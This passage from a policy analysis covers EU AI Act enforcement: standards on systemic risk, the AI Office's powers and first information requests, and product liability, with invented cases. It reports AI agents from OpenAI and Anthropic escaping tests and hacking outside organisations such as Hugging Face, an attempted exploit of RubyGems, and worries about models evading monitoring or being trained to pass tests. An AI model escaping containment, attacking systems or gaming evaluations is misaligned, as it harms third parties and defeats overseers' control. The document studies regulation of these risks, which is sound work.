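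Both measures save time but somewhat reduce participation. Skipping the final vote removes a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry, and a small drafting group is harder for a trade union or consumer group to follow. The argument for speed is that companies cannot prepare for duties whose technical content is unknown. Speed became less urgent in July 2026, when legislators postponed the high-risk duties, but the measures predate that postponement.

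By early December 2026 the Commission had cited only the quality management standard. It will need to cite the standards on bias, risk management and other high-risk requirements well before December 2027 for providers to have time to use them.

### How a standard could specify systemic risk

This programme does not cover the duties for systemic-risk models, but Article 40 would allow a standard to do so. Under *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a general-purpose model that meets a cited standard is presumed to conform with the obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, "to the extent that those standards cover" them. Section 3 includes Article 55, which sets the duties for systemic-risk models. Article 40 leaves out Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying models. A standard could therefore specify how a provider looks for systemic risk,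 but it could not decide which models belong in the category or change the definition in Article 3(65).

How much of the definition such a standard would settle depends on its drafting. Compare two invented clauses:

- "The provider shall test its model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and manipulation risks."
- "The provider shall treat a risk as systemic only if its new model performs at least 20% worse than its previous model."

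The first clause gives a provider that runs the four tests a presumption for those four risks. The clause doesn't cover discrimination, so the AI Office can still ask about it without overcoming a presumption.

The second clause is much more powerful. If a provider found that its new model discriminates 10% more than the last one, it could follow the clause and claim a presumption that this is not a systemic risk and that it need do nothing more. A technical-looking percentage would then have settled, at least temporarily, the dispute over what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means. The Commission could refuse to cite the clause, or a court could find that it misreads the Act, but someone would first have to notice the percentage's effect.

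Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code of Practice only until a harmonised standard is "published", which could mean either publication by the standards bodies or citation in the Official Journal. For EN 18286, these steps were about three months apart. Under the first reading, providers could lose the option of relying on the Code before the standard gave them any presumption of conformity, so a court would probably prefer the second.

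The Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for systemic-risk models. The title of its 2025 request covers only high-risk systems, and the request describes the presumption of conformity only for those systems. Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards covering all the high-risk requirements "without undue delay". For general-purpose models, the article adds the words "as applicable" (European Union, 2024), which seem to leave the Commission some choice about whether and when to request standards.

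Waiting is probably sensible for now, because the Code is easier to revise than a standard. The quality management standard took about 41 months from the first request to citation. At that pace, a standard the Commission requested in January 2027 would gain legal effect in mid-2030, and tests written for the models of 2027 might be useless by then.

The Code's drafters also published three full drafts, free for anyone to read, whereas JTC 21 shows the public its text only at the enquiry stage. A standard would give member states and Parliament a formal right to object, which they do not have over the Code. But they could use that right only after the standard was in the Official Journal and companies were relying on it.

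## The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Providers have no harmonised standard for how to look for systemic risk, but Article 55's duties still apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For the previous year, it could ask developers for information but could not compel them to answer. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the change made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". In the four months since enforcement began, the AI Office has sent questions to more than 30 companies and pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems. It does not appear to have used its new powers to evaluate a model, restrict one or fine anyone.

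### From an information request to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over model providers, roughly in the order it would use them:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission may demand the documents that providers must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may also test a systemic-risk model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.
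3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission may require a provider to comply with its general duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** For an intentional or negligent breach, the ceiling is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

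The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model, without showing that the model is dangerous. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows it to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must find that the provider has, at first sight, broken the Act.

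The same regulation lets the Commission ask for evaluators to have access to a model's source code, its weights (the values it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is a sensible precaution, because a provider that could read the test questions could train the model to pass.

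Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can then see the file, although normally only its outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted papers. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct in question, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

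At each of the first three steps, the AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A dispute about what counts as a systemic risk could therefore end in a settlement, without anyone ruling on the definition.

### The requests of 24 August

Accounts of the first information requests differ on the date. Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. The Commission's confirmation fits that date. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission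 had used its new powers that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, puts the requests on 29 August, three days after Euractiv reported them.

Huxiu also describes a single request about systemic risk to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others. Virkkunen, however, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models, whom she did not name, had received questions about safety and security. The group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal inquiries.

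The safety questions asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen later told the scientific panel the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

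The AI Office titled its letter "Simple request for information". In platform law, the Commission can ask for information by "simple request" or by formal decision, and it can fine a company for failing to reply only if it asked by decision. Euractiv describes a similar rule for AI, under which a fine is possible only after a second request. But Article 101 does not mention a second request, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing the first is enough for a fine. Stan's reading is closer to the text, though the Commission may well send a reminder first.

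In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named two companies under investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests that followed were the ones made in August or later ones.

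By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

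### What OpenAI reported

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a corporate blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

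OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but the date does not appear to be public. If the notification came after the blog post, Benifei was right about the order of events. If it came before, the Office knew about it while Benifei, an MEP who had negotiated the law, did not, and the complaint should be about the Office's secrecy rather than OpenAI.

Article 55 requires a report of a "serious incident" without undue delay. (As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI had also promised a first report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.) The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, which must be death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

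The break-in at Hugging Face, a software company, does not clearly fit this list. Nobody died, and the company is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. The break-in might qualify if the models reached personal data, or if "property" includes a company's computer systems. Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

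OpenAI did not formally report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to outside security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the company as saying that the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information. OpenAI could not confirm the attempted exploit. Because OpenAI reported only the worst of the three incidents, Euractiv infers that the company may read the reporting duty narrowly.

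That narrow reading may be correct. The definition requires an incident that *leads to* harm, so an agent's failed attempt to break into a system does not have to be reported. EU aviation law also requires reports of events that could have endangered an aircraft, because near misses show what is likely to go wrong next. For models that sometimes escape their tests, near misses are probably the most useful information a regulator could have. The Commission told the industry in early September to take incident reporting seriously, but that warning cannot expand what the law requires companies to report.

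Timing is also a problem, because the reporting duty already applied in July but the power to impose fines started on 2 August. A late report that reached the AI Office in July would be hard to punish, while a failure to report that continued into August would be easier to punish.

### Models still in testing

A bigger legal problem is whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Huxiu argues that the duties in the general-purpose chapter therefore start only at release, which leaves out the period when a developer knows least about what its model will do. Constantin reports that lawyers have made the same objection to the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

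Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's *development*, and under Article 52 they may have to notify the Commission of a model before its training ends. It would be odd if the Act required notice of a model in training but did not apply when that model attacked someone. Stan's August article states that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that depends on how a court would resolve this conflict.

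The exemption would help OpenAI less if one of the models involved was already on sale, because running a released model in a test does not obviously turn it back into a research prototype. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the models is Sol, the company's flagship.

Even on the narrow reading, the Act would still cover the incident indirectly. Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test in March and its developer puts it on the EU market in June. The developer would have no duty to report the escape in March, but in June it would have to assess the model's systemic risks, and it could hardly do that properly without mentioning the escape. The AI Office would get an explanation, but three months late and after the victim had repaired the damage.

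### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the whole Office had more than 140 people and its safety unit over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If 30 or more models exceed the computing threshold, the unit has roughly one person per model. Its staff also have to read risk reports, follow up incidents and check companies' answers.

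The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports it. It can also get help from a panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and whether people can still monitor the most advanced models.

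The Commission can appoint panel members directly to carry out an evaluation. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with a model provider in the previous 12 months. The rule is reasonable but awkward, because testing a frontier model usually requires the provider's cooperation, and many of the people with recent experience will have worked with a provider.

Two of the Code's working-group chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, sit on the panel. They know the Code's aims unusually well, so they can usefully advise on whether a company has followed it, but they are less well placed to tell the Commission that the Code's list of risks was wrong.

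### What the AI Omnibus changed

The power to fine model providers came from the original 2024 Act, which delayed it for two years. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, mainly changed the Office's role over AI *systems*. The original Act already let the Office supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company had developed both. The Omnibus strengthened this role and, as NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* explains, made the Office the only authority for certain AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It also provides for an EU-level "sandbox" where companies can test such systems under supervision.

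There is a practical argument for moving this work to Brussels. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. Having 27 national supervisors also adds little when a chatbot works the same way in every member state.

For Grok on X, the change probably puts the AI Office in charge of enforcing the new ban on nudification tools, while other officials in the same Commission department investigate X under platform law. The Commission could examine the model, the chatbot and the platform together. But if it acts slowly, no national AI authority can step in under the AI Act for the systems that only the Office now supervises.

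### What outsiders can see and do

The AI Office has opened three channels for reporting problems. Anyone can use a complaint tool for matters within the Office's exclusive competence. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report its provider for, for example, giving them poor documentation. People who work with AI providers can report breaches through a confidential tool.

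The last of these may be the most valuable, because outsiders uncovered the RubyGems incident. EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but it would probably do little to help an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract.

Complainants have little control over what happens to their complaints. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint from a company further down the supply chain, it must hear that company's views before dropping the proceedings. The implementing regulation gives members of the public no such right. A woman who suspects that a model has marked down her CV can complain to the Office, but she cannot require it to explain why it did not act.

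The AI Office has not published its August requests or named the companies that received them, and most of what outsiders know comes from interviews, speeches and leaks. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer's answer about how it guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the questions, or for the names of companies that failed to publish a document the Act requires.

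Providers have much stronger rights than complainants. A company can ask the EU courts to annul a decision that restricts its model or orders access to it. If it challenges a fine, the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can cancel, reduce or increase the amount as well as review the Commission's reasoning. It is less clear whether a company can challenge a simple information request, because the courts review only acts with binding legal effects.

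This arrangement affects who can test the definition of systemic risk in court. A company can if the Commission reads the definition too broadly and acts on that reading, but if the Commission reads it too narrowly and leaves a company alone, there is usually no decision for anyone to challenge.

### Dialogue and its critics

Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative", and Virkkunen said that not every provider needed a formal request because the Commission had been talking closely with some of them for months. Cooperation makes sense because developers know far more about their models than the regulator does, and the Office's 36 evaluators cannot check everything. A company that expects every admission to lead to a fine will have its lawyers write its answers. Dialogue may produce a better safeguard than a formal case would, and in weeks rather than years.

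The events of 2026 provide some evidence against relying on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated, but the Office still found their documents insufficient. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems incident. Cooperation works best when a regulator can tell whether the information it receives is complete, and the Office has not yet shown that it can.

In November, three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a similar argument in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. Two MEPs and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power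 and test results.

After four months, it is too early to call the Office slow. The Commission took two years to fine X under platform law after it opened proceedings. But that pace is not very reassuring when AI developers replace their leading models every few months. The critics' strongest demand seems to be for more capacity to verify claims, because dialogue and formal enforcement both depend on it.

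### Proving a breach

How much the vague definition of systemic risk matters to the Commission depends on what it accuses a provider of:

| Alleged breach | What the Commission has to show | Does the definition matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an information request, or misleading the Commission | What it asked and what the provider answered | No |
| Refusing access for an evaluation | The decision and the refusal | No |
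| Poor security for a systemic-risk model | That the protection was not "adequate" | Only for classifying the model |
| Failing to report an incident | Harm on the Act's list, and undue delay | Hardly; "serious incident" is the disputed term |
| Failing to assess or reduce a risk | That the risk was systemic and the provider did too little about it | Yes |

In every case the Commission must also show intent or negligence before it can impose a fine.

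Suppose the AI Office learns that the provider of the biased CV-summarising model had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. To prove that the provider wrongly failed to assess it, the Commission would have to win the disputes over "specific to" and the Union market. Until then, the provider had been free to settle both for itself.

Negligence would be even harder to prove. The provider could reply that scholars read the definition in three ways, that the Code leaves the decision to the provider, and that the Commission itself dropped discrimination from its published examples. EU courts also expect a penalty to have a clear basis in law.

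A fine is still possible. EU competition law has penalised "abuse" of a dominant position for decades, and "abuse" is no more precise than "systemic". A company that must have known its conduct was anti-competitive cannot escape a competition fine by arguing that it misunderstood the law. But competition lawyers can consult many judgments, and there are none on Article 3(65). When the Commission found in 2014 that Motorola had abused its position in a patent dispute with Apple, it imposed no fine, partly because no EU court had yet ruled on the issue. The Commission might treat the first disputed case about systemic risk the same way.

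The definition also limits the measures the Commission can take under Article 93. The Commission can order a provider to comply with its general duties under Articles 53 and 54, but that part of the article does not mention Article 55. Before ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". This standard is lower than proof, but the concern must still be about a risk that meets the definition.

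The Commission has an easier task with cyberattacks and loss of control, because both are on the Code's compulsory list. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so they can hardly deny that these risks are systemic. Meta, which did not sign, could still dispute this. The known safety questions since August have concerned security, outside testing, monitoring and escaped models, all of which fit that list well. Nothing public suggests that the AI Office has asked any provider to justify leaving discrimination out.

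## Compensation for harm under EU liability law

The AI Act provides for fines but gives people harmed by a model no right to compensation. To get money from the developer, they have to sue, usually in a national court. From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules on defective products should make suing considerably easier for people with physical injuries, but the rules offer almost nothing to victims of discrimination or election interference. The Commission had proposed a second law for other kinds of harm but withdrew it in 2025.

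### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People who claim compensation usually have to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. This is hard when the evidence is on the defendant's servers and even the defendant cannot fully explain a model's answer. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants.

First, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. A victim could have requested such an order before deciding whether to sue, if the claim was plausible and the company had already refused to provide the evidence. If a company disobeyed an order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question.

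The proposal would also have eased proof of causation. For example, a provider might train an automated triage system on poor data, in breach of the AI Act, and the system might tell a man having a heart attack to stay at home. His family would have had to prove the breach, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the advice, and prove that the advice led to his death. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the advice, unless the provider proved otherwise.

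None of this fitted systemic-risk models well. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an update to match the final AI Act, still limited disclosure to high-risk systems. But it adopted the Act's definition of "provider", which includes model developers, so a court could perhaps have ordered a developer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system built on its model. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page describes a 2024 study by Parliament's research service that recommended covering general-purpose AI explicitly.

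The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and completed it that October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Yet the Commission originally presented the proposal as good for business, estimating that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market, mostly by making companies' legal exposure more predictable.

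The argument did not divide neatly into left and right. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal, defended it by arguing that Europe has 27 different liability laws. He was willing to drop it if it added nothing useful. Parliament's internal market committee called it "premature and unnecessary" because the AI Act and the new product rules had not yet taken full effect. According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, the committee also complained that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios, and feared that outside investors would fund lawsuits that small firms could not afford to fight.

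Nobody could expect the AI Act to fill a gap in compensation, though it was reasonable to wait and see how the new rules worked. In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to sue the Commission over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Socialist and Green MEPs reopened the dispute in October 2026 by calling for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

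### What the revised product rules cover

Under the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), a claimant must prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them, but not fault. The law expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble (*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability*, 2024) names AI systems and software used over the internet.

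The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and the EU corrected it in May. Models already on sale probably stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, until their developers substantially modify them.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. The preamble excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand, which will have to pay if the agent injures someone but not if it loses a customer's money.

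A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, including some misuse, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A product is not defective just because a competitor offers a better one, so showing that newer models make fewer mistakes would not be enough to prove that an older model is defective.

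Claimants with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, in a form that they can understand. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle that explodes.

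If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It normally has a defence if the defect arose after launch, unless its own software updates, or its failure to provide necessary ones, caused it. It cannot limit its liability to victims by contract.

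### Late national laws

EU countries must pass national legislation to implement a directive, and many are behind. By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's new rules start on time (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

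An Austrian patient cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, because a directive does not itself impose duties on private parties. However, a judge must interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to sue the state for failing to put it into national law on time.

Even countries that transpose the new Product Liability Directive on time will have different rules. Finland lets claimants recover for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany still lets manufacturers of most products use this as a defence. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier tests for "excessive difficulties" in proving a claim. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, wants the Commission to explain the directive's presumptions. Its members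 would probably prefer a narrow explanation, but claimants also need to know what "likely" means.

### An overdose from a medical app

In an invented case, a firm with 15 employees launches an insulin app in 2027, built on a new AI model with systemic risk. A patient photographs her glucose meter. The model reads 5.5 as 15.5, and the app recommends eight units of insulin instead of three. She injects them, collapses, spends four days in hospital and loses €3,000 in wages.

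A person harmed by an app built on another company's AI model can sue the app firm as the product's manufacturer and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the person can recover the full amount from either. If the developer is American, the person can also sue the representative that the AI Act requires it to have in the EU.

Damage is easy to prove because her injury counts as damage and her lost wages result from it. National law decides whether she also gets money for pain and suffering. Proving that the *app* is defective should not be difficult either. People are entitled to expect a dosing app to read a meter correctly, and a court might call the mistake an obvious malfunction.

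Proving that the *model* is defective is harder. The developer might argue that a general-purpose model cannot read every photograph correctly and that the app firm should have asked users to confirm the number. A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) would give more responsibility to whoever has more control. The developer controls how well the model reads numbers, but the app firm decided to use those numbers for insulin without checking them.

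The patient can ask the court to order the developer to disclose its tests on reading numbers from photographs. The EU rules cover disclosure by defendants and leave disclosure by other companies to national law, so she has a reason to sue the developer as well as the app firm. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.

Causation should then be fairly simple to prove, because a sudden fall in blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose. The developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, since such models are well known to misread numbers. A ban on medical use in the developer's terms would not bind the patient, though it might help the developer argue that the app firm was to blame. A court could reduce her compensation if she carelessly ignored an obviously wrong reading.

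The developer could also argue that the model only supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. This argument is weak for an app that calculates a dose, because the software's operation causes the harm. It would be stronger if the patient had asked a general chatbot about insulin and followed its advice.

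She will probably get compensation, but perhaps only from the app firm. Either way, she does not have to show that the model posed a systemic risk.

### A distorted election and a biased rental market

In a second invented case, three million voters ask another new model about the parties' programmes before a national election. Its answers make one party's tax plan sound slightly more expensive than it is. If this changes the vote of one user in 200, the party loses 15,000 votes and perhaps several close seats.

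Letting agents use the same model to summarise 100,000 applications from members of an ethnic minority. Without the model's bias, agents would have invited 20% of them to view a flat, but they invite only 18%. This is how the claims compare:

| | Insulin app | Election | Rental applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Injury | Lost votes do not count | Discrimination does not count by itself |
| Claimant | The patient | The party is not an individual, and voters have no personal injury | Individuals, but they may not know that they are victims |
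| Defect | Unsafe dose | Biased answers are hard to describe as a lack of *safety* | The same problem |
| Causation | Traceable to one reading | Almost impossible to trace to particular voters | Measurable for the group, but not for a particular applicant |

Both new claims fail first on the requirement to prove damage. An applicant who developed clinical depression could meet that requirement, but would still have to prove a defect and a causal link.

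Adding discrimination to the list of recoverable damage would not solve the causation problem. The agents reject 82,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 would have had a viewing without the bias. The chance that any one rejected applicant lost a viewing because of the bias is therefore about 2.4%. Even the directive's easier standard of proof requires a *likely* causal link, and a 2.4% chance is too low to meet it.

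The withdrawn AI Liability Directive probably would not have helped these claims succeed either, even though it covered a wider range of damage. It excluded cases where an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. The letting agent read the summary and chose whom to invite, and the voters decided how to vote. The proposal would have helped some victims, as MEPs who want it back argue, but it suited harm from a single automated output much better than harm spread across a society.

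Rejected applicants can still use equality law, which shifts the burden of proof once they show facts that suggest discrimination. But the obvious defendant is the letting agent, who may not have known that the summaries were biased.

### Codes, standards and broken safety duties

Following the Code of Practice does not protect a developer from a product liability claim. The directive has a defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but a voluntary code that lets a company choose its own risk limits can hardly have forced the company to make a defective product. The directive also does not extend a harmonised standard's presumption of conformity to compensation claims. Similarly, the presumption did not decide the Irish contract claim over crushed rock.

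A good record still helps the developer, because the court considers all the circumstances when deciding what safety people could expect. A claimant could also point out that the developer had signed the Code and then skipped a test it had promised.

A breach of binding safety law is more useful to a claimant because the court may then presume a defect. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems seem to qualify. The liability directive's preamble gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. But the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so until then the insulin patient would have to rely on a breach of existing medical device rules.

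It is less clear whether a breach of the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 would lead to the same presumption. A claimant could argue that a duty to assess and reduce risks to public health is a safety requirement. The developer could reply that Article 55 concerns large-scale risks across the Union, not individual errors such as a misread glucose meter. The claimant's argument would be stronger if a model had helped someone make a biological weapon that made people ill, because the duty is meant to prevent that kind of damage.

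Even then, the claimants would need to show that the provider had neglected a risk the law required it to address. A narrow definition of systemic risk therefore leaves victims with fewer breaches to cite. The court would take into account any earlier Commission restriction on the model, but the restriction alone would not create a presumption.

### Suing together

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of many consumers for compensation or an order to stop unlawful conduct. If the insulin app injured 400 people, one action could spread the cost of lawyers and medical experts.

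Collective action helps much less when individual claims have no legal basis. An organisation representing all 82,000 rejected applicants could prove that about 2,000 of them had lost a viewing, but not which ones. If a viewing were worth €500, the total loss would be €1 million, or about €12 for each rejected applicant. Some national laws, such as France's, compensate people for a lost chance, but the applicants would still need a right to compensation for this kind of harm.

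An order to stop unlawful conduct may be more promising than a claim for compensation. The AI Act is on the list of laws that approved organisations can enforce, and they can seek such an order without proving that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. A consumer association might therefore ask a national court to order a provider to assess discrimination as a systemic risk. The judge could refer the definition to the Court of Justice, which would give the public a way to challenge a narrow reading.

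The association would face two serious obstacles. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and a provider would argue that this excludes private actions. The association would also have to show harm to consumers, which would be easier to show for people looking for a flat than for voters or job applicants.

### Liability for catastrophes

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced models should have wider duties of care. These duties would begin during development, because a model might escape or be stolen before release. Developers would have to record unexpected capabilities, document difficult safety decisions and have a plan to stop. Like nuclear operators, they would also be liable for misuse by others if their own security measures had been inadequate.

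The new product rules did not yet apply when Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026, but they would not have helped the company anyway, because it is not an individual and its servers are professional property. If the model was still in testing, OpenAI could also have argued that it had not yet placed it on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

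Kierans and colleagues rely mainly on American law, where courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio, although few tugboats had one. They are less reliable on the AI Act and wrongly say that Article 55(2) gives the AI Office access to companies' documents. Their general point still applies in Europe, because a developer that publicly promises a safeguard gives claimants a standard for judging its conduct.

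One objection is that insurers could not cover such liability. An insurer of 1,000 unrelated apps, each with a 1% yearly chance of a €1 million claim, expects to pay €10 million a year and will rarely pay more than €20 million. If all 1,000 apps use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is still €10 million, but a bad year costs €1 billion. Insurers also have few past disasters from which to estimate the chance of a bad year.

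Kierans and colleagues propose limiting the liability of developers who earn a safety certificate, on the model of US nuclear liability law. That would make the developers' maximum loss more predictable, but victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above the limit. If the limit were €10 billion and the damage €100 billion, they would bear €90 billion. The revised Product Liability Directive forbids such limits, whereas the 1985 directive let member states cap liability for identical defects at €70 million or more.

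Companies also object to the uncertainty, since they cannot easily prepare for a duty whose content a judge will decide after an accident. Clear documentation rules would help. Kierans and colleagues accept that these rules might slow development at first, but expect greater legal certainty to make up for it.

The effect on smaller companies is harder to dismiss. A start-up that builds on someone else's model may have to pay the victim in full and then try to recover a share from a much richer developer, whose contract may limit what it owes. The directive lets a small software maker agree with a larger manufacturer that it won't have to reimburse the manufacturer for a defective component, but it doesn't similarly protect a small app firm that buys a defective component from a large supplier. Wider duties for frontier developers could therefore help small firms if the law also stopped developers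 from using their contracts to pass the cost back.

Limiting the liability of certified developers would also give considerable power to whoever wrote the certificate's conditions. If a developer could earn the certificate by testing for the Code's four compulsory risks, the certifier would have decided both what counts as responsible conduct and which victims might not be fully compensated.

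## Arguments over who should hold the power to define

Each provider currently decides which risks count as systemic beyond the four named in the Code, and the Commission supervises. Most of the scholars and campaigners who object want someone with a public mandate to decide instead, but they disagree about who. Some of them also underestimate the arguments for the current arrangement.

### Seven candidates

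This is a rough comparison. "Correction" means how easily someone can change a definition that turns out to be wrong.

| | Democratic authority | Expertise | Speed | Resistance to capture | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
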